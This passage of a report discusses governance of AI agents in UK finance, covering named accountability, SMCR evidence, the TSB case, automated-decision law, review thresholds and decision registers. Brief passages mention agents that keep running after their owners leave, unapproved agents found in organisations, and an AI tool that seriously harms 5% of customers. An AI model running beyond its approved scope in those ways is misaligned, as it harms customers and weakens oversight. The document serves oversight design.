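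The researchers would plant false requests with known right answers, at the rate errors normally occur. They would then count how many errors get through and how many honest customers each route wrongly refuses.

To distinguish reliably between a route that misses 20% of errors and one that misses 30%, the bank would need about 290 errors on each. If 1% of requests contain an error, that means 29,000 requests per route, and testing all three routes would take almost nine months of the bank's work. Planting more errors would be quicker, but it might make the clerks more alert than they are in ordinary work. The mammogram experiment had the same problem. Because the evidence on time pressure is mixed, the bank could also vary the clerks' workload during the test to find out how many cases an hour they can handle before they start missing more errors.

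We lack data on how long a fault in a safeguard lasts before somebody notices. Firms could measure this by disabling a check in a realistic copy of the system on random days, without warning the people who watch it. Public accident reports can't supply that figure. They can't supply a failure rate either. Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents, but we can't calculate a rate from that count without knowing how many evaluations ran without trouble.

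Duplicates and invented fees suit such experiments because they have right answers, but there is often no right answer to whether a customer's bereavement justifies an exception. Researchers could have several experienced staff decide each of these cases independently, then compare the clerks' and the monitor's decisions with the staff's on the cases where the staff agreed. They couldn't measure an error rate on cases where the staff split evenly.

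## Whether personal accountability changes conduct

A weekly test would catch a broken duplicate check, but someone at the refund bank has to insist on running it. Supporters of named accountability expect the head of customer service to insist, because she will have to answer for the failure. Critics think naming her makes no difference until the bank needs someone to blame. The Senior Managers Regime has been in force for ten years, but most of the evidence from it consists of managers' opinions.

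### What managers say about the regime

The most detailed public evaluation is the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA surveyed 140 banks and insurers in early 2020, and 120 replied. It also interviewed practitioners, questioned its own supervisors and examined regulatory data. Of the senior managers who replied, 94% said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, and 83% said it had improved how they and their immediate colleagues worked. Around 70% of the PRA's supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

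The survey's main weakness is that the PRA was asking firms it supervises whether its own rules worked. The PRA acknowledged this and advised some caution. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample was less than 10% of about 1,500 financial institutions. This is a smaller problem, because 120 well-chosen firms can be enough and a response rate of 86% is very high.

Other studies have a similar weakness. The FCA interviewed 45 people at 15 firms for a 2019 review, according to Behavox's *FCA Releases SM&CR Banking Stocktake Report* (2019). Worksmart's *FCA's SMCR Stocktake Report* says the FCA did not check their answers against documents. The trade association UK Finance surveyed 60 senior managers at 25 institutions and reported a "meaningful and tangible change in culture", according to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. These studies agree, but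 most of their respondents were the same kind of people.

A survey of ordinary bank employees is a little more persuasive, because they were judging their bosses instead of themselves. In 2016, 58% told the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. By 2019 the figure was 66%. But the survey covered a wider range of employees by then, and it had no comparison group of firms outside the regime.

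### Pay, fines and investigations

Records of what firms and regulators did are less encouraging. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious events that led them to cut a responsible person's bonus. The PRA could not confirm that the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent. Its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) still describes the regime as "widely regarded" as having made firms safer and sounder, but that describes the regime's reputation.

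Fines under the regime are rare. From March 2016 to September 2020, the FCA opened 34 investigations, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years*. The FCA and PRA jointly imposed that fine of more than £642,000 in 2018 on Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, according to GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*. By 2024 the two regulators had concluded only three cases against senior managers for breaking the conduct rules, two of them about reasonable steps, according to JD Supra's *Former chief executive of bank fined*.

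Mondaq's *FCA Enforcement Watch and beyond* describes a later case, in which the FCA decided in 2025 to fine and ban the fund manager Crispin Odey. That decision went to the Upper Tribunal, a court that can overturn it. Six of 23 cases the FCA has listed concern only individuals, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

According to Latham & Watkins, the regulators acknowledge that the regime has worked better as a deterrent than as a source of fines. That may be true, but three fines in eight years would also be consistent with managers having little reason to fear the regime. Some of its effect may not appear in the enforcement figures. By 2020 the PRA had never formally rejected an application to become a senior manager, but in the year to September 2020 firms submitted 1,360 applications and withdrew 98. Some of the withdrawn candidates presumably realised that the PRA would turn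 them down.

### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

The closest precedent for a failed AI system is an ordinary IT disaster at TSB, a UK bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB used to run on the systems of its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell bought it, TSB arranged for Sabadell's technology company, SABIS, to build and operate a new platform. TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, was responsible for the move and the relationship with SABIS.

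TSB switched platforms over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, along with technology in the branches. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took about eight months to resolve it.

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) describes what Abarca knew beforehand. SABIS depended on 85 other companies, four of which it considered critical. On 5 April, SABIS wrote to him that it expected the platform to be ready, although some tests were unfinished. Three of the four critical suppliers had confirmed they were ready, and the fourth did so on 10 April. But these confirmations were partly predictions, and all but one came with outstanding tasks or tests.

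On 17 April, Abarca assured the board in one paragraph that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied he could rely on its confirmation. The memo recommending the switch was 972 pages long, but the board's papers didn't include SABIS's letter.

The PRA found that Abarca had failed to take several steps that the refund bank could also easily skip when its supplier updates the agent.

| What Abarca did not do | The equivalent for the refund agent |
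|---|---|
| Ensure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after services it had launched early ran into trouble | Reassess the supplier after an earlier update caused wrong refusals |
| Get enough assurance that SABIS and its critical suppliers had finished their preparations | Ask for the supplier's test results instead of a promise that the tests will go well |
| Get enough assurance about how SABIS managed those suppliers | Ask whose model the supplier uses and how it checks that company's changes |
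| Investigate or challenge SABIS's confirmation before relying on it | Run the bank's own 200 old requests before accepting the update |

The PRA fined Abarca £116,600, or 15% of his income for the year, and reduced this to £81,620 because he settled. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. TSB had already paid the PRA £18.9 million.

Abarca doesn't fit the idea of a moral crumple zone well. He chaired the committee that oversaw delivery of the new platform, and nothing in the notice suggests that he lacked the power to ask SABIS for an updated letter. The PRA expected him to ask harder questions of the people who might have found the faults in the code, not to find them himself.

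The case is weaker evidence on whether accountability prevents failures. Abarca had been personally accountable since the regime's first day, and TSB still went ahead with a platform that wasn't ready. But he had also played a key part in postponing the original November 2017 date, and nobody can tell whether he would have done so without the regime. Final notices also leave out successes. If another bank's technology chief sent back a vague letter and delayed a launch, the regulator would have had nothing to investigate.

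### Developers who feel accountable

In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues studied accountability and AI more directly. They emailed a survey to 8,000 Microsoft developers and received 448 usable responses. Developers rated how accountable they felt for tasks such as coding, testing and mentoring, then described in their own words what they did and didn't want AI to do. Three language models sorted 1,535 of these descriptions into five levels of autonomy by majority vote. Two researchers checked a sample and largely agreed with the models.

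Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, even if they would still approve it before it took effect. The odds ratio was 0.82 per standard deviation of accountability (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98). If 60% of developers who felt average accountability would let AI do a task, about 55% of those one standard deviation above average would. The difference is modest, and the interval only just excludes no difference.

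Accountability had no clear association with whether developers would let AI's decisions take effect without their approval (odds ratio 0.91, interval 0.76 to 1.09). This result is more relevant to the refund bank, because its agent pays without approval. Developers were more willing to give up approval when a task was mentally demanding (odds ratio 1.20), so an overworked manager might let the agent decide even if she feels accountable.

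The study can't show that accountability caused the caution. Developers may feel most accountable for the riskiest tasks and keep AI out because of the risk. The study also recorded what developers said they would accept, not what they did, and all of them worked for one company that encourages AI use. Feeling responsible for code is also different from facing a fine or a ban. Most importantly, the study didn't measure whether the cautious developers produced better software. If the AI was better at a task than they were, their caution may have made the software worse.

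### Answering for the process or the result

The PRA criticised how Abarca checked SABIS, though a reasonable check might still have missed the faults. Psychologists call this kind of scrutiny process accountability, where people have to explain how they made a decision, as distinct from outcome accountability, where they answer for the results.

In a 1999 review of earlier experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability improves judgement only under certain conditions. It works best when people know before they decide that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know. People tend to say what the audience wants to hear if they know what that is, and to defend what they have done if they learn only afterwards that they must explain themselves. Choudhuri and colleagues draw on this research when they recommend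 that developers answer for how they reviewed an AI's work as well as for the finished product.

In one of the experiments behind this view, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) asked people to decide whether to put more money into a failing product. Those who expected others to judge how they decided were less likely to keep investing in it than those who expected others to judge the result. One likely reason is that a person who fears blame for a loss has an incentive to gamble on recovering it.

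Later tests have complicated the finding. De Langhe and colleagues (2011) compared the two kinds of accountability in three studies that asked people to estimate something from several clues. Process accountability led to better judgements when each clue added to or subtracted from the answer independently. The advantage disappeared when the meaning of one clue depended on another, apparently because having to explain one's method encourages a step-by-step analysis that doesn't suit such problems. Judging a customer's story about a bereavement may well be a problem of this second kind.

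Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for a ten-month tournament. Contrary to the usual result, the forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. However, those who answered for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others.

The forecasters made many predictions and regularly learned whether they were right. Luck matters less over many decisions, and people can learn from the results. The refund bank also makes many decisions, so it could fairly judge the head of customer service partly on the share of wrong refusals. A bank replaces its whole platform perhaps once in a decade, and one good or bad weekend is weak evidence of how well its technology chief prepared. The regime's test of reasonable steps seems right for decisions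 like that.

### What personal liability costs

A manager whose steps a regulator may examine will want a record of them. UK Finance's *SMCR* reports that some respondents thought the regime had led firms to focus on recording decisions instead of looking at culture more broadly. Even a very long record can be incomplete, as when TSB's 972-page memo left out the letter that mattered.

The UK government now accepts part of this criticism. Its *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) concludes that several of the legal requirements don't improve governance or conduct, and the government aims to halve the regime's burden. Firms complained most about having to certify every year that staff below the senior managers were fit for their jobs, which several called a formality. A bill to remove that requirement from the legislation was before Parliament in July, according to Simmons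 & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). The government intends to keep senior managers personally accountable, so it is mainly criticising the paperwork around them.

Liability may also make managers avoid useful systems. Suppose the bank's clerks wrongly refuse refunds to 300 customers a month and an AI agent would wrongly refuse 200. The head of customer service might still keep the clerks to protect her career, because 300 scattered human mistakes attract less attention than 200 mistakes by a machine she approved. As a result, 100 more customers a month would be wrongly refused refunds.

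In the PRA's survey, half of the firms said the regime had made the industry more risk-averse. Some of that was intentional after 2008, and some firms blamed unclear expectations about documentation. The survey didn't ask about AI. The regime hasn't stopped firms from adopting AI agents, but it might help explain why so few let them make decisions about customers.

The most worrying effect would be if people became reluctant to report errors. Firms must notify the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 notifications about senior managers, across about 7,850 senior roles, a number it considered modest. There may have been few breaches, but firms also have a reason to avoid formal discipline. A notification can damage someone's career, because a new employer must obtain references covering the previous six years.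 The PRA found that firms were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment in their references, and it wondered whether some references were "unnecessarily punitive".

However, 61% of firms in the survey said the regime had improved how they report misconduct. The regulators also punish concealment. In April 2026 the FCA decided to fine Carlos Fuenmayor, a senior manager at BancTrust, £99,600 for failing to disclose an action abroad, even though the firm's head of compliance had advised him to disclose it. He has challenged the decision at the Upper Tribunal. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* describes a trend towards such cases.

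A threat like this may stop managers from hiding misconduct, but its effect on honest mistakes is less clear. In Amy Edmondson's 1990s study of hospital medication errors, units with better-rated leadership reported more errors, probably because nurses felt safe discussing them. If fewer staff report problems with the refund agent after the bank names a manager, it could mean that they feel less safe reporting them.

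### Data that would settle the matter

The regime's staggered start offers a way to measure its effect. It applied to banks from March 2016 but to most other firms, including mortgage lenders that aren't banks, only from December 2019. Researchers could compare how the rate of upheld mortgage complaints changed at the two kinds of lender between those dates. If accountability prevents harm, the rate should have fallen further at the banks. Other reforms affected banks in the same years, so the comparison would be imperfect, but still much better than asking managers for their opinions. There seems to be no published study of this kind.

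For AI, a large firm could run an experiment. It could randomly assign its AI systems to one of three arrangements:

- a committee is responsible for the system;
- a named manager is responsible; or
- a named manager is responsible, sees weekly error figures and can pause the system.

The firm would then plant harmless faults and count how many get fixed within a week. It would need about 170 faults under each arrangement to reliably distinguish a 50% fix rate from a 65% one. It should also count how many problems staff report voluntarily and how often managers shut down systems that were working well.

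If naming a manager helped only when she also had the figures and the power to pause, the critics would be right that a name alone achieves little. If a name alone also worked better than the committee, supporters would have evidence they currently lack. However, the firm couldn't randomly assign the threat of an FCA ban, so researchers would have to estimate its effect from comparisons like the one between mortgage lenders.

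## Choosing which decisions need a named person

Until someone runs studies like these, a firm has to choose which decisions need a named person without knowing how much naming someone improves conduct. For some decisions, the law already determines part of that choice.

### UK rules on automated decisions

Since 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has given UK firms more freedom to let software make important decisions about people. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. The safeguards apply when a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone and there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it.

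The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces these rules, published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) in March. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), software makes a decision only if it evaluates personal information. A payment system that rejects a type of card the business doesn't accept is applying a decision that a person made earlier. The duplicate check at the refund bank does the same, but the agent makes a decision when it judges a widow's story.

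Refusing someone £60 usually isn't significant in this legal sense, though it might be for a customer who needs the money for food that week. The ICO wants firms to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they are confident they can tell whom a decision seriously affects. The bank probably can't tell that from a refund request, so it would be safer to treat every refusal as significant.

Under the ICO's test for meaningful involvement, the reviewer should look at the case before the decision takes effect, consider the data behind it, understand the system's logic and limits, and have the authority to change the result. The test applies to every case, so spot checks and designing the system don't count. The head of customer service is therefore not meaningfully involved in any refund, even though she set the caps. A doctor who signs a denial every 1.2 seconds would surely fail the test too.

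In the UK, the bank can still legally let software make a decision that fails the test, as long as the bank tells customers about the decision and lets them respond, get a person to intervene and contest the result. The bank would also need a customer's explicit consent, or one of a few narrow legal grounds, if a significant decision relied on sensitive data, such as her explanation that she missed a payment because she was in hospital.

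For most significant decisions, the bank can therefore either involve a competent person in every case or keep competent people available for anyone who objects. The second option is much cheaper, but it helps only those who object, and Cigna expected just 5% of its patients to appeal.

AI agents complicate this because they often make a series of small decisions. Suppose one agent flags a customer's payments as odd, another scores her as a likely fraudster and a third freezes her account. A clerk who confirms only that the payments took place has little influence on the freeze. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects firms to assess the whole workflow, and that human input at one point won't necessarily be meaningful. The ICO also suggests registering each agent to an owner. The rules on automated decisions require a capable reviewer but don't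 say who answers for the system, so registering an owner comes closer to naming an accountable person.

The details may change soon. *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the Act lets ministers define by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. The ICO is also preparing a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code probably won't take effect before 2027. Malcolm (2026) says in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that guidance on AI agents is due in spring 2027.

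### Stricter rules in the EU

The EU still gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision that software makes alone, unless they consent, a contract requires the decision, or a law authorises it. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for breaking this rule. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or poor customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The drivers lost their income from Uber. The case covered events between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has appealed.

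The UK's looser rules on automated decisions might not have protected Uber. *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, points out that a UK firm also has to offer people a way to contest such decisions, including a human review.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's credit or screen job applicants. As Li and colleagues summarise it, Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with oversight suited to each system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

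Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect for credit and hiring systems on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now August 2028. Noon (2026) warns firms in *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability* not to use the delay to put off preparing, since UK customers can already demand a human review.

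The refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, because it doesn't assess anyone's credit. If the same bank used AI to decide on loans for customers in Ireland, it would have about a year to find people for the Article 26 role. A trained credit officer could oversee the loan system while the head of lending answers for the bank's lending.

### Criteria for other decisions

Most of an agent's decisions fall outside these rules, so a firm needs its own way to sort them. Li and colleagues propose grading each stage of a task as high, medium or low on four dimensions:

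- how easily someone can verify the output;
- how far errors spread through later steps, and whether anyone can reverse them;
- how much people disagree about the goal; and
- how much accountability the decision carries, which depends on its consequences and on whether a rule requires an answerable person to sign.

The grades point to five types of task, each with a different place for human judgement. The bank's decisions might sort as follows.

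| Decision | Type of task | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|
| Block a refund the bank has already paid | Mechanically verifiable | Someone checks the rule before launch |
| Pay or refuse an ordinary £60 request | Statistically auditable | Someone designs regular sample checks and reads the results |
| Trace a suspected fraud through many accounts and freeze them | Long and open-ended | Someone checks the work along the way and again before the freeze |
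| Decide how generous to be to the bereaved | Goal-generating | The head of customer service decides, with AI as an adviser |
| Report a customer for suspected money laundering | Accountability-terminal | The officer whom the bank has appointed for this purpose decides |

One agent's work can fall into several types. When a coding agent changes a program, software can check that the program still runs, but testers can only sample how it behaves, and a named person may need to sign off on its release. It therefore makes more sense to grade each decision separately than to label the whole agent "high risk".

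Li and colleagues include size of harm in accountability weight, along with legal requirements for a signature. A bank would do better to grade the two separately, because a decision can ruin someone even when no rule requires a signature. The advice on signatures is also a little circular, since it amounts to saying that a decision needs an answerable signatory if the rules require one. The other dimensions are more useful, though the paper gives no formula for combining them. It also acknowledges that the grades are qualitative judgements, so two managers could easily grade the same decision differently.

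Insurance Thought Leadership's *What Decision Rights Should AI Have?*, an opinion piece by the programme manager Matthew Arthurs, offers insurers a quicker test with three questions: is the decision reversible, who answers for it, and would that person sign their name to it in front of a regulator? Arthurs would delegate reversible, low-stakes, high-volume decisions to software and have people audit a sample. For most consequential decisions, AI would prepare the case and a named person would decide. That person must be able to defend the decision without pointing to the model's score.

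Arthurs would also reserve some decisions for people alone, including any that affect vulnerable policyholders. AI could supply facts for these decisions but no recommendation, because people who have seen a recommendation compare every other option with it. The experiments on automation bias support this concern but don't show that a ban on recommendations is necessary, since a clerk who commits to an answer before seeing the recommendation gets some of the same protection. The signature test is also flawed because it measures the manager's nervousness as well as the decision's risk.

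### When a review pays for itself

For decisions about money, a firm can calculate part of the answer. Suppose 2% of the refund agent's payments are wrong. A careful review takes a clerk 12 minutes, which costs £4 at £20 an hour, and clerks catch 60% of the errors they see. Reviewing a payment saves money only if the expected loss it prevents is more than £4:

Break-even refund = £4 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6) ≈ £333

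A review costs £4 and prevents an expected loss of 72p on the average refund of £60. Reviewing 10,000 refunds of that size would cost £40,000 and save £7,200. A review is expected to save more than it costs when the refund is above £333.

The break-even refund depends on what share of errors the reviewers catch. If they are tired and catch only 20%, it rises to £1,000. A bank that requires approval above £500 is in effect assuming that its clerks catch at least 40%. If they catch 20%, the bank spends £4 to save £2 on a £500 refund, and it won't know this unless it has tested them.

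The threshold also rises if the bank can recover some of the money it wrongly pays. If it can recover half, a review prevents only half as much loss and the break-even refund doubles to £667. Fraudsters may prefer large refunds, which would lower the threshold. If 5% of refunds above £200 are wrong and the clerks again catch 60%, the break-even figure for those refunds is £133, so the bank should review all of them.

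Reviewers also make mistakes. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. This is partly because people sometimes change a correct answer to a wrong one. If clerks block 1% of the correct payments they review, and each mistake costs the bank £50 in complaints, the original £333 threshold rises to about £374.

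### What the sum leaves out

The calculation counts only the bank's losses. When the agent wrongly refuses a £60 refund, the bank is £60 better off unless the customer complains, so by this calculation reviewing a refusal is never worth the money. Uber had a similar incentive, because suspending one driver by mistake costs a company of that size almost nothing, while the driver may lose most of a month's income. A legal right to a human review also applies even if the review costs more than it saves.

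Some harm is hard to reverse, however much the bank spends. If the agent could freeze accounts, freezing a balance of £200 might make a customer miss her rent and lose her home. The bank could unfreeze the account the next day, but it couldn't give her back the home. Li and colleagues recommend checks before irreversible actions, and automatic safeguards where the action happens too fast for a person to step in. The bank could have a trained clerk review every freeze before it takes effect, whatever the balance, or let software hold only the suspicious payment until the clerk arrives.

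The sum also assumes that errors occur one at a time. Suppose someone loads a faulty price list that shows every fee as £300. The agent reads this list, as does the rule check that compares each refund with the fee, so both accept £300 as correct. About 333 customers write in that day. Each payment is below the £333 threshold, so no clerk sees it, and the bank would lose most of £100,000. Lowering the threshold would help only if clerks noticed the pattern, but they would probably be using the same price list.

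A cap on total spending stops this even if nobody understands the fault. With a daily cap of £30,000, the agent can make 100 of these payments before it has to stop. A cap can also limit harm to customers. June's update made the agent refuse ten bereaved customers a day, 210 in all. A limit of five such refusals would have stopped it on the first day.

A named person has to set limits like these because the bank can't calculate them from the break-even sum. The bank can estimate the 2% and the 60% from its own records, but it has no record of faults that have never happened. The head of customer service can't blame the estimate if she sets a limit that turns out to be wrong.

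### When every control worked

The hardest cases are those where people get hurt even though nobody broke a rule and no safeguard failed. Addleshaw Goddard gives a hypothetical example in which a senior manager approves an AI tool that makes decisions about customers. The tool tested well and sped up decisions in a pilot. Advisers had warned her that it might behave unexpectedly in some cases because of technical limits that nobody could yet overcome, and her firm put imperfect protections in place. The average decision time then falls from a month to two days. Customers get the same result as before in 95% of cases, but in the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm.

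She has to explain this to the regulator either way, but it is disputed whether she also deserves a penalty. The FCA's guidance on its conduct rules refers to "personal culpability", which depends on whether the conduct was deliberate and whether it fell below a reasonable standard. Addleshaw Goddard thinks there are strong arguments that she isn't culpable, but that the matter is arguable under the current rules.

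In her favour, she tested the tool, took advice and acted on it. Deliberately launching a tool is different from deliberately harming customers. The old process also did harm, because a month is a long time to wait for an insurance payout after a fire. If regulators punish managers whenever a careful decision turns out badly, managers will keep slow processes whose failures nobody notices.

The case against her begins with what the 95% gained, which was the same result about four weeks sooner. Among 10,000 customers, 9,500 waited less and 500 suffered serious harm that the old process would presumably have avoided. If the harm averaged £1,000 each, it came to £500,000, or about £53 for every customer who got a faster answer. That might be worthwhile for families waiting to repair their homes, but not for people disputing a bank charge. In both cases, the customers who were harmed weren't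 the ones who benefited.

The pilot would also trouble a supervisor. If 5% of cases fail badly, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes no such failures is less than 1%. So a pilot that "tested well" either measured speed without checking whether the results were right, or used cases unlike the later ones. She could have asked which customers the pilot included and who had checked their outcomes without understanding the technology.

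Her actions after the launch matter at least as much. At 10,000 cases a month, the tool harms about 115 people in its first week and 3,000 in six months. If she tracked outcomes weekly and paused the tool after the first bad week, it would be hard to call her unreasonable. But if she looked only at processing times, the tool would have seemed a great success for six months. The duty of responsibility covers continuing breaches as well as new ones, so her good intentions at the launch wouldn't protect her for long.

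On balance, a manager in this position shouldn't be penalized for approving the tool if the pilot checked outcomes on a fair sample and still didn't reveal the problem. She should have to justify every week the tool kept running after she could have known about the problem. The limits of the technology are a weak excuse if she could have left the riskiest cases to people, but a better one if nobody could have told beforehand which cases those were.

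### Putting a name to the remaining risk

Addleshaw Goddard's manager heard that the tool might fail "in some cases". When she approved it, she accepted a risk that nobody could quantify. A formal risk acceptance would have named her as the person accepting a stated level of residual risk.

Suppose the manager had recorded that she would tolerate serious failures in up to 1% of cases, or 100 people a month, and would pause the tool at 2%. A failure rate of 5% would be well outside what she accepted, and she would have to explain how quickly she noticed and whether she paused the tool. If she had accepted 5%, she would have to defend harming 500 people a month for the sake of speed. Few managers would sign that, which is a good reason to make them write down the figure.

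A signature means little if the person signing has no authority to accept the remaining risk. Wang and Liu (2026) argue in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* that doing the work doesn't give anyone that authority. In their example, an online shop wants to distinguish orders that customers cancelled from orders that expired because nobody paid. AI agents can quickly make this change throughout the shop's software. But a payment might arrive just after an order expires, and someone has to decide whether the shop can accept the consequences. The agents can't accept that risk, and approving the code doesn't give a programmer the authority to accept it.

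In some organisations one person has the final say over such risks, while in others several people must each give approval for their own area. Wang and Liu point out that counting approval steps doesn't reveal which arrangement a firm has. If the chief executive can routinely overrule the compliance officer, the compliance officer's approval is only advice. Nobody has yet tested the paper's theory in practice, but a firm can apply this part by checking what happened the last time someone refused to approve a launch.

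At the refund bank, the head of customer service could accept that some honest customers will wait until morning. If the compliance officer has a real veto over legal risks, he must agree too. Each area can still have one manager, because the head of customer service answers for choosing to run the agent and for its results, while the compliance officer answers for his judgement that it was lawful.

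Neither of them can accept every risk. A manager can't sign away a customer's right to contest a decision, and recording that the bank expects to break the law would only make matters worse. It is also odd for a bank to "accept" a risk that falls on its customers, since those wrongly refused bear the cost. The bank could change this by paying for regular checks of past refusals and repaying every customer it finds was wrongly refused, whether or not they complain. Most of the cost would then come out of the manager's budget, which would give her a reason to want fewer wrongful refusals.

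## How to document where the line falls

The refund bank has decided that a clerk should review refunds above £333, the amount above which a review saves more than it costs. The people who chose that figure may have left in two years, and anyone who wants to change it will need to know how they chose it. The bank therefore needs a written record of what the agent may decide, who is accountable for it and what would make the bank reconsider.

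### The decision register and the operating limits

The first record to make is a decision register, which lists the decisions an AI system makes, the limits on each decision and who answers for it. A register that lists tools instead is useless. A row that reads "refund agent, customer service" hides several decisions, including whether to pay, how much to pay and whether to refuse. The bank at first built its controls around payments and forgot refusals. A separate row for refusals, with an empty controls column, would have made the gap obvious.

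Noon, who advises UK boards on AI, treats a list of AI tools as only a start. A regulator or court can rely on the list once each entry has a named accountable person and the firm reviews it on a set schedule.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar register for AI agents. Each agent has a named owner, who writes one line on what it is for. The agent gets no permissions beyond what that job requires, and it shuts down on its expiry date if nobody has renewed it. The paper's reason is that an agent keeps following an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. It cites a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, but it calls the figures rough, and a seller of control tools commissioned the survey.

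If the agent stopped completely on the expiry date, more than 300 refund customers a day would be left without an answer. The bank could instead let the agent keep preparing refunds but require a clerk to approve each one. At 12 minutes a review, that would take about 12 full-time clerks, a workload that would probably prompt someone to renew the entry.

A large bank can't keep a detailed record for every AI tool that tidies up emails. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into three tiers. Reversible lookups need no approval, medium-impact actions need an analyst's countersignature, and severe or hard-to-reverse actions need a named person's approval and a written justification. The system also logs the reason for each action's tier. A bank could similarly vary the detail in its register according to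 the impact and reversibility of what each tool does.

The operating limits come next and set out what the agent may do without asking anyone. A written limit has no effect if the software enforces a different figure or none at all, as with Knight Capital's $2 million position limit. Whoever fills in the record should therefore copy each figure from the live system, not the policy document, and note the reason for it. The £333 depends on how often the agent is wrong, what a review costs and how many errors clerks catch, so someone should recalculate it if any of these changes.

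### Control owners and the accountable person

For each control, the bank needs to know who keeps it working and when that person last tested it. An entry that says only "the technology team", or gives a name without a test date, is not enough. Jarmak keeps a similar record for the approval steps in her own software, with one row for each of seven classes of action. Each row names an owner and classifies the step as mechanical, where software blocks the action until a condition holds, or attentional, where a person has to look at evidence and decide. The distinction helps because a mechanical step may enforce the wrong condition, while a person may click through an attentional one without examining the evidence. Jarmak offers the seven rows as an example and has no evidence that they improve results elsewhere.

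The next entry names the person who must explain the outcome. Mondaq advises that the FCA will expect a firm to be able to explain who oversees its AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them. At the refund bank, these are the refunds team leader and the head of customer service, respectively. The entry should name the head of customer service and give the date she took the job, since the job title alone won't show who held it in June. She also needs a deputy with the same authority and working logins, or a serious problem during her holiday will wait until she returns.

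Rosenbacke and colleagues call a name "decoration" if the record behind it can't change anything. *Governing AI execution as institutional infrastructure*, a sponsored write-up of an industry roundtable, says that making a single owner accountable often puts responsibility on the people least able to control the outcome. The bank can guard against this by listing the named owner's powers, such as pausing the agent or delaying an update, beside her name.

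Even leading AI developers are often vague about who owns a risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the documents in which developers explain how they manage severe risks. Six developers scored 75% on their procedures for deciding whether to release a model. Only Microsoft scored 75% on naming who owns the risks, with NVIDIA and Anthropic at 50% and xAI at 25%. Developers seem to find it easier to write a procedure than to name an owner, though these scores are the evaluators' judgements and developers may have revised their documents since.

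### Escalation triggers and risk acceptance

An escalation trigger needs a condition that can occur, a recipient and a response deadline. If the bank set an alert for daily refunds above £30,000, it would never fire because the cap would block the payments first. An alert at £25,000 would work. The bank should also record alerts that prevented a loss, because the FCA wants firms' incident reporting to cover significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Paypers.

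The risk acceptance records how much harm the bank expects when every control works, and who agreed to it. The agent would pay out £600,000 a month if it granted every request, so at an error rate of 2% the bank should expect to lose at most £12,000 in an ordinary month. A fault could cost up to £30,000 in a day, or £90,000 over a long weekend if nobody noticed. The £12,000 excludes harm to customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, which needs a separate figure.

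A risk acceptance needs figures and the signature of somebody with the authority to accept the risk. As Wang and Liu point out, a chart of who is responsible for or consulted on each task may not show whether the signer has that authority, so the record should state where it comes from and who can overrule the signer.

### Logs and review events

Logs of approvals and overrides show what people did with the agent's proposals. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) recommends "decision journals" that also record the agent's inputs, the policy conditions that applied and the action that followed.

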